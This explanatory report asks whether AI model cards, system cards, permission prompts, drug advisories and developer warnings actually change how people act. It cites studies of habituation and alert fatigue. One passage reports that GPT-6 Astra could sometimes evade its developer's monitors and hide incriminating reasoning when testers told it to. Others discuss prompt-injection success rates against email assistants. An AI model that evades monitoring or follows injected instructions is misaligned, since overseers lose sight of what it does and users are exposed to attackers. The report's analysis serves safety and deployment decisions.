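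Crisan and colleagues also built an interactive card to see whether a better design would help. It had a short summary in plain language and expandable technical details. Readers could test the model on their own sentences or check its accuracy for particular groups of people. A warning appeared when a group was too small for its result to be reliable. Of the 20 analysts, 18 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

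The setup of that comparison favoured the interactive card. Everyone saw the ordinary card first, so they already knew something about the model when they saw the interactive one, and the researchers demonstrated the interactive card before people used it. They were also asking people about a card they had designed themselves. Still, the analysts' reasons are believable. Many praised the layout and wording, which an ordinary card could also use.

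More features can also add clutter. Four of the analysts complained of information overload. In the Hugging Face study, most of the eight respondents were overwhelmed by an interactive card from Nazneen Rajani, a co-author of *Interactive Model Cards*, though a few really liked it. Better design also did not make the ethics material effective. The interactive card shown to the analysts included example sentences meant to prompt thought about sensitive subjects, but only four analysts said these might start a discussion. Two worried that more guidance on safety would give people a false sense of security.

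Developers have their own complaints about risk sections. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) worked with 16 experienced AI developers to design a better risk section. The developers wanted it to list risks specific to the model, in order of importance, and to link each risk to actual uses and ways to reduce it. For a speech-recognition model, "may be biased" would become something like "may misrecord what some people say in a virtual meeting", followed by a remedy. In a later test, most developers preferred these reports to ordinary model cards.

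### What a deployer needs to know about "Critical"

System cards are much more specific than the average model card, but they take more work to understand. OpenAI announced in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a completely new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

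Suppose the small firm is thinking of building its email assistant on Astra. The "Critical" threshold measures what the model can do with the right tools and access, and the firm decides which tools its assistant gets, so the label isn't necessarily a reason to avoid Astra. An assistant that can only read mail and draft replies has little opportunity to attack a network, but one that can also run commands on the law practice's computers has a lot more. To act on the disclosure, the firm has to work out what a statement about the model means for its own product.

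A firm also has to know which version of the model a result refers to. OpenAI ran several of its safety tests without the safeguards that surround the model in normal use, to measure the model's own behaviour. Those results may make the product look more dangerous than it is. But a firm that accesses the model without the same safeguards would need to assume that the results apply to its own use.

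The disclosure also matters to organisations that don't plan to use Astra. If one company can build a model that finds unknown flaws, others probably can too, and some of their customers will be criminals. The response is to install security updates faster and expose fewer systems to the internet. A security engineer would see this at once, but the manager of a law practice might reasonably conclude that a warning about somebody else's AI model had nothing to do with the office server.

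Readers can also misunderstand percentages. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in its automated tests, up from 96.23%. This is a big improvement, since the share of attacks that succeeded fell from roughly one in 27 to one in 480. But an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 88%. Real attacks are not independent, and the firm's assistant may be easier or harder to fool than the test system. Even so, readers would be wrong to conclude from the 99.79% figure that the approval step is now unnecessary.

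Useful warnings sometimes appear in passages that seem meant only for researchers. The third-to-last point in OpenAI's summary is that Astra's "monitorability" has decreased. This means the model is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in the first place, but a firm that planned to supervise an agent mainly by checking its reasoning should probably check its actions as well. A reader needs some background to infer this from the word "monitorability".

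A deployer can do very little in response to other thresholds. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic says the previous model, Mythos 5, was also between the two levels. A company using the model for customer service has no obvious decision to make based on this information. For most deployers, the most useful detail is that Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5.

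The practical consequences are easier to find in a product announcement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's safeguards send many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models, and teams doing legitimate work in these fields can apply for adjusted safeguards. Customers must also accept that their data will be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring. A biotech firm would want to test its product on the less capable models too, and a law practice would want to check the retention rule against its duties to clients. These instructions are clearer than most AI documentation, perhaps because they concern what the customer will experience rather than what the model might do to other people.

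### When the reader is a program

A developer may never read the documentation if an AI agent writes the code that connects the model to the product. An agent can read a long document to the end, and language models can readily extract risks from a card. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to identify the risks in their 2,672 cards. On a sample of 50, its results matched those of human readers 90% of the time.

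Finding a risk on request is much easier than changing a design because of it. GPT-4o had instructions to look for risks, definitions of what counted as one, and the relevant section. An agent told to build an email assistant by Friday may open only the page that explains how to call the model. Even if it reads the warning, it may lack the authority to drop a feature its user asked for. It could tell the user, but then a person again has to read, understand and act on a warning.

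Programs can also miss information that a person would see. Erfan and colleagues tested a tool that turns a model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components, origins and known limits. Security software could check these lists automatically for every model a company uses. But the tool found limitations for only about one model in six, and software that relies on its lists would miss any warning the tool failed to extract from the page's prose.

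## How quickly do people stop responding to repeated warnings?

People start paying less attention to a security warning the second time they see it. Compliance falls more slowly. In a three-week experiment with phone apps, it dropped from 87% to 55%. Some of what looks like habituation is people sensibly ignoring warnings that are nearly always wrong.

Habituation is a decline in a person's response to something that keeps recurring. According to a theory that Groves and Thompson published in 1970, the brain forms a model of a thing the first time it encounters it, automatically compares later encounters with that model, and responds less when they match. Habituated people ignore a warning without deciding to and may not know they are doing so. Their response should return, at least partly, after a break or when the warning looks different, which helps researchers tell habituation from other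 reasons for ignoring a warning.

### Fewer glances each time

When a person sees the same picture again, habituation appears as weaker activity on a brain scan and fewer fixations on an eye tracker. Fixations are the brief pauses in which the eye takes in part of an image.

People's response to a repeated warning starts to decline almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply at the second exposure to a warning and kept falling after that.

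In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day, for three seconds each, and rated how severe they were. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the rest changed in appearance. The researchers also included ordinary software images that participants had not seen before, to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

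The average number of fixations on a warning fell 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number by about 0.25, for a total drop of about 0.76 by the fourth showing. People regained about half of that, 0.37, overnight. The remaining loss of about 0.4 a day adds up over four nights to nearly the total decline. A person who sees the same warning several times a day therefore starts each morning slightly less attentive to it than the morning before.

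A 19% drop in fixations doesn't mean that people ignored the warnings. People may look less at a familiar warning because they already know its instructions, and still follow them. The volunteers were also lying in a scanner looking at 260 images a day, and their answers had no consequences.

### Three weeks of risky apps

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured compliance. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps every weekday on their own Android phones. The apps came from a store that the researchers had secretly built, and a screen listing the app's permissions appeared before each installation. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule, so they knew what the warning meant. They also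 had a reason to obey it, because the instructions said they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

The students saw about five permission screens a day. The share of risky apps that students refused fell from 87% to 55% in the group whose screens always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% in the group whose screens kept changing.

In the study's statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by just under 3%. But the odds started at about 8 to 1, and after 71 warnings, roughly three weeks' worth, they fell to about 1.2 to 1, or a 54% chance of refusing. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusing, enough to offset about 29 warnings, although that estimate was barely statistically significant.

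The decline may have causes other than habituation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned to treat the warnings as false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of the students with changing screens, who mostly kept refusing. Because students were randomly assigned to their screens, that reply holds for the 21-point gap between the groups. It doesn't explain the 11-point decline in the group with changing screens, which could be due to habituation, learning that the warnings were false alarms, or boredom with a three-week task.

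### How far a new look helps

The changing screens came in 16 versions, half of them animated, and students saw a new set of four every four days. To choose the changes for their brain-scan experiment, the researchers had tested 12 variations in an earlier experiment, where a warning symbol, a red background, a wobble and a zoom held attention best. The changes worked even though every student in the changing group noticed that the screens varied.

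Three weeks is short, however, and someone who uses the same software for years would see all 16 versions many times. Responses still declined when the screens changed, but more slowly. Changing a warning's appearance also only gets people to look again, which wastes more of their attention if the warning contains nothing useful.

Designers often put new content in a familiar dialogue box. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues got people used to a dialogue box by showing it in rapid succession, then changed the message inside. Only 14% of participants noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

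### When ignoring the alert is right

Hospitals have studied this problem longer than software companies have. Prescribing software shows an alert when a doctor orders a drug that might be dangerous, for example because it interacts with another drug or the patient is allergic to it. Doctors can usually override the alert. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

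Many overrides are medically justified. Pharmacists and doctors who reviewed the cases judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Common reasons were that the patient had already tolerated the drug or that the doctor would monitor the patient. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly reasonable. For drug interaction alerts, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, so the same kind of alert can be nearly worthless in one hospital and important in another.

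Dismissing most alerts can be dangerous even when most of the dismissals are appropriate. In one study in the review, doctors overrode 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 84.5% of the overrides appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, doctors rightly dismissed about 81, wrongly dismissed about 15 and accepted about 4. Even if all 4 acceptances were correct, doctors acted on only about one in five of the alerts that deserved action.

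People tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it proves right, which psychologists call probability matching. A doctor who responds less to an alert after learning that it is usually wrong is not habituated in the strict sense. A new design may help against habituation, but if people have correctly concluded that the alerts are mostly false, only fewer false alarms will help.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effect of repetition from those of workload and work complexity, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts each year. If repetition alone wore people down, acceptance of a new reminder should have peaked early and then declined. Only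 one of six new reminders followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and acceptance may have fallen because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

The number and quality of reminders mattered more. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and another 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. These results support overload and false alarms as explanations more than habituation. But six reminders are not many, and clinicians who see thousands of alerts a year may have habituated to the format long before a new reminder arrives. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study that did find a decline, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

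Removing irrelevant alerts is an obvious remedy, but its benefits are easy to overstate. After one hospital did this, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen that far without any change in their behaviour. If they had been accepting 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that everyone dismissed, they would then accept 7 of 50, an override rate of 86%. They would still have 50 fewer interruptions.

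People who have reasonably judged a warning irrelevant can start dismissing it automatically. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician described reading an alert properly the first time, then forgetting by the next day which drugs it named but still being sure it was irrelevant. Some of the clinicians interviewed broke the habit only when they changed roles or made a mistake.

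### "Approve" 97 times out of 100

Software developers now face something similar when they use coding agents, which are AI programs that write code and run commands on a developer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before doing anything risky. Such a prompt is an active warning, meaning that it interrupts the developer. It appears at the moment of the risky choice, which should give it a big advantage over a warning in a PDF.

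Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of how much attention people pay. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a developer who read every word would also approve. Anthropic contrasts this rate with how often users reject a plan that Claude has proposed, which is 39% of the time. People therefore don't click "yes" to everything, but the comparison is loose because a developer may reject a plan just because it is a clumsy way to write the program.

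Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate is almost the same as the 14% who noticed the changed message in the 2013 experiment, although the tasks were very different.

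Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this decline, but so could testers learning that every previous prompt had been harmless. Testers who click quickly might also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and part of the decline could come from their making up more of the group at that point.

Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, and repetition within the session can't explain those failures. Perhaps the testers brought habits from their own work, did not recognise the danger, or did not care what happened to a test environment. They were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's files were at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a low figure for humans, because it was using the results to justify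 replacing the prompts with its automated check as the default. So 13.6% may be too low for developers at work, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for the prompts to be reliable protection.

A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start with permission prompts switched off. The command-line option for this is called --dangerously-skip-permissions, so its users have to type a warning to turn the prompts off. Some of them probably have good reason to, for example because they run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm. Other developers have set up standing permissions that have much the same effect. Anthropic reports that 5% of active command-line users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow whole programming languages, which is nearly as broad.

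### Is it laziness, trust or arithmetic?

Reading every prompt may not be worth the time. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds (both numbers are invented). Catching the one dangerous command then takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes of reading. That time is worth spending if the command would have deleted a customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file, so a sensible developer would read selectively.

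In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. About a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, but 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. If developers checked risky requests this carefully, more of Anthropic's testers should have caught a clearly dangerous command. The discrepancy may arise because the two groups were different people, but developers may also overestimate how closely they check.

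Experienced users may be shifting their attention from approving each command to watching the agent work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in a usage study by Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching the work and stepping in when something looks odd could be better supervision than approving each command, but it doesn't help when a command does its damage in a second.

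Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make developers more careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who had not. Heavier use doesn't seem to explain the difference, which remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents surely doesn't cause carelessness, but the result suggests that a system card's account of past accidents may not make readers check each command.

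An approval prompt can fail even when the user isn't habituated to it, because some prompts show too little for attention to help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine because the danger is inside the script. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often prompts fail.

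### From pop-ups to system cards

None of these experiments measured habituation to documents, so applying the fall from 87% to 55% directly to system cards would be a guess. System cards don't interrupt anyone, and even a team that follows every release sees new ones weeks or months apart. People in the experiments recovered some of their attention overnight, so the automatic kind of habituation should be weak after a gap of several months.

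Other evidence makes a weaker version of the worry plausible. Habits formed with one warning can spread to others that resemble it. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) describes an experiment in which people who recognised a warning from a website they trusted were less likely to read a similar one on another site. People also accept consent dialogues out of habit when the dialogues look like familiar boilerplate, according to Böhme and Köpsell (2010), cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). AI documentation has plenty of boilerplate, since most risk sections on Hugging Face are copies. A developer who has read "may generate harmful content" on 20 model cards has little reason to read it carefully on the next.

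The number of messages may matter as well as their similarity. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, which are more like documents than pop-ups are. Each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. If half the recipients would remember a message when they got one a week, about 37% would remember it with two a week and 26% with three. Teams that use models from several providers receive model cards, policy updates and security notices from each, but nobody has shown that they forget these at the same rate.

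Research on warnings inside AI products has not yet established how quickly users stop responding to them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of the disclaimers that accompany chatbot answers, raises the possibility that users stop noticing them but does not measure it. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested real-time risk warnings for chatbot users, calls for longer trials to find out whether people keep paying attention once the novelty fades.

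Skipping a familiar caveat in a system card is often the right choice, just as overriding an allergy alert often is. A customer-service company that had read about Mythos 5's biological risks could skim the unchanged rating for Mythos 5.1 without losing anything useful. Skimming is risky when an important change appears in a passage that readers think they already know. A developer who had learned from earlier cards to skim the summary could easily have missed the point about GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability.

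## Do doctors and software engineers act on warnings written for them?

Doctors and software engineers act on some warnings, but their response is uneven. Doctors prescribe a drug about 6% less on average after a regulator warns about it. Use of some drugs has collapsed after a warning, while other warnings have changed almost nothing. In a small experiment, software developers fixed most of the insecure code that a warning pointed out.

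Doctors and software engineers are the closest well-studied counterparts to the people who build on AI models. Like AI developers, they are trained and busy, and when they ignore a warning, the harm often falls on someone else, such as a doctor's patient. Drug warnings also tend to reach doctors as letters and label changes, which are more like a system card than a warning sticker on a ladder is.

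Doctors are an imperfect comparison for AI developers. They meet their patients and can lose their licences, and most of the warnings below came from a regulator, which, unlike an AI provider, has nothing to sell. These differences suggest that developers will comply less readily.

### What the regulator asks for matters

Some harms are discovered only after a drug is on sale, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then has to tell doctors. It can publish an advisory, have the manufacturer send a letter, or require a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

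Dusetzina (2011), *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*, reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings about 16 drug classes. The review groups the warnings by what the FDA wanted doctors to do. The right-hand column below adds a comparable request to someone deploying AI.

| What the FDA asked for | What doctors did | Similar request to an AI deployer |
|---|---|---|
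| Monitor patients more closely | No large or lasting change, even after repeated advisories | Have a person check the model's work |
| Don't prescribe two drugs together | Changed gradually, mostly after a year or more, or repeated warnings | Don't let an agent both read private mail and send messages |
| Don't use the drug in certain patients | Prescribed less to those patients, and also to others | Don't use the model for medical advice |
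| Be generally cautious | Varied widely | Remember that the model "may generate harmful content" |

The top row is discouraging because human oversight is such a common recommendation in AI documentation. Monitoring takes effort at every appointment, and a doctor who skips it sees no consequence that day.

Dusetzina also found that warnings changed prescribing more for new users of a drug than for people already taking it. If AI is similar, a team choosing a model for a new product should be easier to influence than one whose product already has customers. Doctors moved away from a drug faster when they had an alternative, and specific or repeated messages worked better. But doctors and patients were largely unaware of the FDA's specific recommendations, so many may have been responding only to the news that a drug was dangerous.

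### The average effect is small

Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, give the best estimate of what an advisory achieves by itself. They studied 24 advisories from Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US. For each one, they projected the drug's earlier usage trend forward and compared it with actual use in the 11 months after the advisory. They then subtracted the change in a country that had issued no such advisory, or in an earlier period if no country was suitable.

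Prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8% after the 20 advisories that did not concern the dose (95% confidence interval about 1% to 11%). They fell by more than 5% for eight of the 20 drugs, and by more than 10% for five of those eight.

Morrow and colleagues excluded advisories that came within six months of another intervention, such as a second advisory. Their average is therefore a fair guide to the effect of a document published without much support, as most AI documentation is. The exclusion also means the sample probably lacks some of the biggest drug scares.

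Weatherburn and colleagues' earlier review of UK warnings, which Morrow and colleagues discuss, found much larger effects. Prescribing changed by 34% when a warning recommended a change in practice because the drug's approved uses had changed, and by 11% when it was only meant to make doctors aware of a risk. But many of the studies it covered involved just four drug classes, and publication bias may have inflated the results.

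Both reviews offer tentative evidence that telling doctors what to do helps. In the 2022 study, prescriptions fell by 11% after the five advisories that gave explicit advice about an immediate prescribing decision, and by 4% after the other 15. With so few advisories, that difference could easily be due to chance. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compares two warnings in Scotland about giving antipsychotic drugs to older people with dementia. The evidence of an effect was much stronger for the 2004 warning than for the 2009 one, which differed markedly in its design and in how it reached doctors. This fits the pattern, though two warnings five years apart can differ in many other ways.

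A count of prescriptions is also an imperfect measure of compliance. If an advisory asks doctors to watch patients more carefully, they could comply fully without prescribing less. After a US advisory about the sleeping pill zolpidem, doctors moved to lower strengths as intended, but the average quantity per prescription rose, and the total amount dispensed went up by about 18% relative to the comparison period.

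### A drug that doctors dropped

Rosiglitazone and pioglitazone are closely related diabetes drugs. In May 2007 the FDA warned about rosiglitazone's risks to the heart and circulation. It issued a warning about their whole drug class in August and another about rosiglitazone in November.

Cohen, Rabbani and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Glitazone Use Among Office-Based Physicians in the U.S., 2003–2009*, tracked rosiglitazone use through a nationally representative survey of doctors' visits. Monthly visits at which doctors treated patients with the drug fell from about 420,000 in February 2007 to 130,000 in May 2008. Use had not recovered when the data ended in June 2009.

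The FDA's warnings can't explain all of this decline. Rosiglitazone use had already been falling by 16% a year for two years. On that trend it would have reached about 340,000 visits a month by May 2008, which leaves roughly 210,000 of the 290,000 lost visits unexplained. The warnings may account for some of these, but so may a 2007 analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of rosiglitazone's effect on heart attacks, which the news media covered heavily. Cohen and colleagues attribute the decline to the combined effect of the research, the advisories and the publicity.

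Doctors also had an easy way to comply, because they could instead prescribe pioglitazone, a drug in the same class that treats the same disease. The class-wide warning in August applied to pioglitazone too, but its use held up, and by the last year of the study it accounted for 77% of all visits involving either drug. Doctors seem to have treated the warning as if it were about only one of the drugs and switched to the other.

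Doctors do not seem to have looked closely at which patients were most at risk. About a third of the people taking these drugs also had a diagnosis such as high blood pressure or heart disease, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout. It would have fallen if doctors had cut prescriptions more for those patients than for others.

*FDA Warning and Removal of Rosiglitazone From VA National Formulary* (2013) reports that patients in the health system for US military veterans stopped taking rosiglitazone at a higher rate after the FDA's warning, and at a still higher rate after the system took it off its list of approved drugs. Removal is closer to a guard than to a warning, because it changes what a doctor can easily order.

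Some patients' blood sugar control worsened when they stopped taking rosiglitazone. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, rose by 0.12 percentage points among those who switched to another drug and by 0.46 points among those who stopped without a replacement. It hardly changed among those who stayed on rosiglitazone. Patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, but the pattern makes sense, because a warning is much easier and safer to follow when the reader has an alternative.

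### A drug that doctors kept giving to the wrong patients

Cisapride was a popular heartburn drug that could cause a fatal heart rhythm in susceptible people. In June 1998 the FDA expanded the boxed warning to say which patients should not take it, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals. The list included people with certain diseases and people taking certain other medicines. One was the common antibiotic erythromycin, as AHRQ's *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action* explains. (AHRQ is the US government's agency for research on the quality of health care.)

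*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, 2000) compared the year before the warning with the year after it at three sites, using records of more than 20,000 patients in each year. The share of cisapride users who should not have been taking it fell from 26% to 24% at one site, from 30% to 28% at another, and from 60% to 58% at the third. Even at the lowest of these rates, more than 5,000 people would still have received the drug in the second year despite having a condition or taking a medicine on the list. The reductions were also minor among people who started cisapride after the warning, so old habits with existing patients can't be the main explanation for the small change.

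UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012), an account of Dusetzina's review, is more favourable. It describes a large change in how often doctors prescribed cisapride alongside drugs that interact with it, and dates the change to this same alert, the third on the subject. Both findings could be right, because Smalley counted patients with dangerous diseases as well as dangerous drug combinations. Suppose 4 of every 100 users had been taking an interacting drug (an invented figure) and half of them stopped. Dangerous combinations would fall by 50%, but the number of patients at risk would fall by only 2 per 100 users.

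The warning failed even though it was specific and came from an authority that doctors take seriously. Complying with it was hard work. Doctors could not simply stop prescribing cisapride, since it was acceptable for most patients at two of the three sites. For each prescription, they had to check the patient's history and other medicines, some of which another doctor might have prescribed. The FDA does not supervise individual prescriptions, so a doctor who skipped the check would usually hear nothing more about it.

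Prompt injection is more like the cisapride problem than the rosiglitazone one, because the danger comes from combining two abilities, reading private mail and sending messages. A developer has to check every product for such combinations, and check again whenever someone adds a feature. Switching to another model doesn't remove the danger the way switching to pioglitazone removed the risks specific to rosiglitazone.

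### Warnings that reach too far

Readers can also respond to a warning by making changes it didn't recommend. AHRQ's *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes* reports that when the FDA advises against a drug for particular patients, use falls a lot in that group and modestly among people who are not at risk. Researchers call the second decline spillover.

Regulators in Australia and the UK warned that pioglitazone might cause bladder cancer and described the patients most at risk. Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues found in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories* that use then fell substantially in both countries, but no more among high-risk patients than among others.

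Using less of a helpful drug can also cause harm. After the FDA issued warnings about varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, its use fell 38% among patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* raises the possibility that this decline damaged public health, since some of those patients presumably kept smoking.

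The most disputed case is antidepressants for young people. In 2003 the FDA warned that these drugs might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in under-18s. A boxed warning followed in 2005, and in 2007 the FDA extended it to young adults. The FDA intended doctors to keep prescribing the drugs where it made sense and to monitor their patients more closely.

*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of what followed the warnings and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more, and it found no evidence of an increase. Several found that young people received less mental health care after the warnings. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a proxy for suicide attempts, then rose markedly, as did deaths by suicide.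 HMP Global Learning Network reported Soumerai's conclusion that the warnings may now be doing more harm than good. It also noted the review's caution that one study is weak evidence for conclusions about monitoring.

Defenders of the warning cite the clinical trials behind it, in which about 4% of young people on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with about 2% on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry argued in *Duty to Warn* (2020) that such trials are better evidence than population trends. Suicide rates can rise for many reasons in the years after a warning, and a count of poisonings misses most other kinds of suicide attempt.

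The evidence that care declined is stronger than the evidence that the decline caused deaths. Both sides may also be right about the facts they emphasise. The drugs could raise the risk of suicidal thoughts in some patients, while the response to the warning left others without treatment they needed. In that case the warning would have been accurate but still have done harm, because doctors skipped the monitoring and cut back on treatment.

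Deployers of AI could make the same mistake. A law firm that reads about prompt injection might ban its email assistant when an approval step would have been enough. If staff then paste clients' messages into chatbots on their own phones, the firm may be worse off than before.

### A warning inside the programmer's tools

Programmers use libraries of ready-made code for difficult jobs such as encryption. These libraries often offer both strong and weak methods, and the program works with either, so a weak choice can go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues changed one such library, PyCrypto, to warn programmers who chose a weak method.

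The warning appeared in red in the program's output when the developer ran the code. It named the weak method, identified the line that used it and stated that the data might leak. It also gave secure code to use instead and a way to switch the warning off. The warning had all four parts on Wogalter's list: signal word, hazard, consequence and directions.

The researchers emailed more than 38,000 programmers and advertised in developer forums. The invitation didn't mention security. Fifty-three people finished and gave usable answers, and they had nearly 16 years' experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned people to the ordinary library or the altered one. Each person attempted two short tasks for an imaginary app that volunteers would use to record abuses in dangerous places.

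The warning appeared in 11 tasks, and developers made the code secure in 8 of them (73%). Developers using the ordinary library made the same kinds of mistake in 22 tasks and corrected them in only one. The difference between the groups is equivalent to an r of about 0.72 on the scale used in the consumer meta-analyses, compared with 0.39 for labels that ask people to use a product safely.

Eleven warnings is a small sample, and many people dropped out. About 78% of those who started with the altered library didn't finish, compared with 55% in the other group. The warning can't explain most of the dropouts, because only five of them had seen it. Even if we count those five as failures, the success rate is still 8 out of 16, against 1 in 22. But the volunteers were probably more motivated than most programmers, and the story about dangerous places encouraged them to think about security.

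The warning appeared in only 11 of the 22 cases in which people using the altered library wrote insecure code, because the researchers had not programmed it to recognise every mistake. So developers fixed about 36% of all the insecure solutions in that group. In the end, 51% of the group's solutions were secure, compared with 27% in the other group.

Complying meant replacing only a line or two of code, though even this caused some trouble. In the encryption task, seven people saw the warning: five fixed their code, one ignored the warning, and one tried to suppress it. Only two of the five used the suggested code unchanged. The other three chose a different secure setting, and two of those three seem to have struggled to get the suggested code working.

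The experiment lasted a single session, so it did not test whether developers would still respond after a year. This kind of warning should lose its effect more slowly than the approval prompts in coding agents, because it appears only when the code uses a weak method and stops once the developer fixes the problem, while approval prompts keep appearing however careful the developer has been. The warning's design could also improve. A later study, *Listen to Developers* (2020), points out that designers had based such warnings on research with ordinary computer users and on the opinions of security experts, without consulting developers.

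Timing may matter as much as content. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched them build something with an AI coding assistant. None mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, including those who had described the relevant dangers in the interview a few minutes earlier. If engineers can fail to apply what they know that quickly, they are unlikely to think of a system card they read last month at the right moment. They don't have to remember a message that appears in the program's output. When an AI agent is writing and running the code, it will receive the message too and can make the change itself.

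### Emails to the owners of vulnerable servers

The developers in that experiment were already working on the faulty code. When a provider announces a new hazard, most people have to stop doing something else to respond, so they are less likely to do it.

Durumeric and colleagues tested whether emailed warnings led server operators to fix Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in April 2014. It affected OpenSSL, encryption software that a large share of the world's websites used, and let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. A free update fixed it. About three weeks after the flaw became public, the researchers scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable and emailed the operators of about half of them, leaving the rest until later as a comparison. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that 39.5% of the first group patched their servers within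 about eight days, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed.

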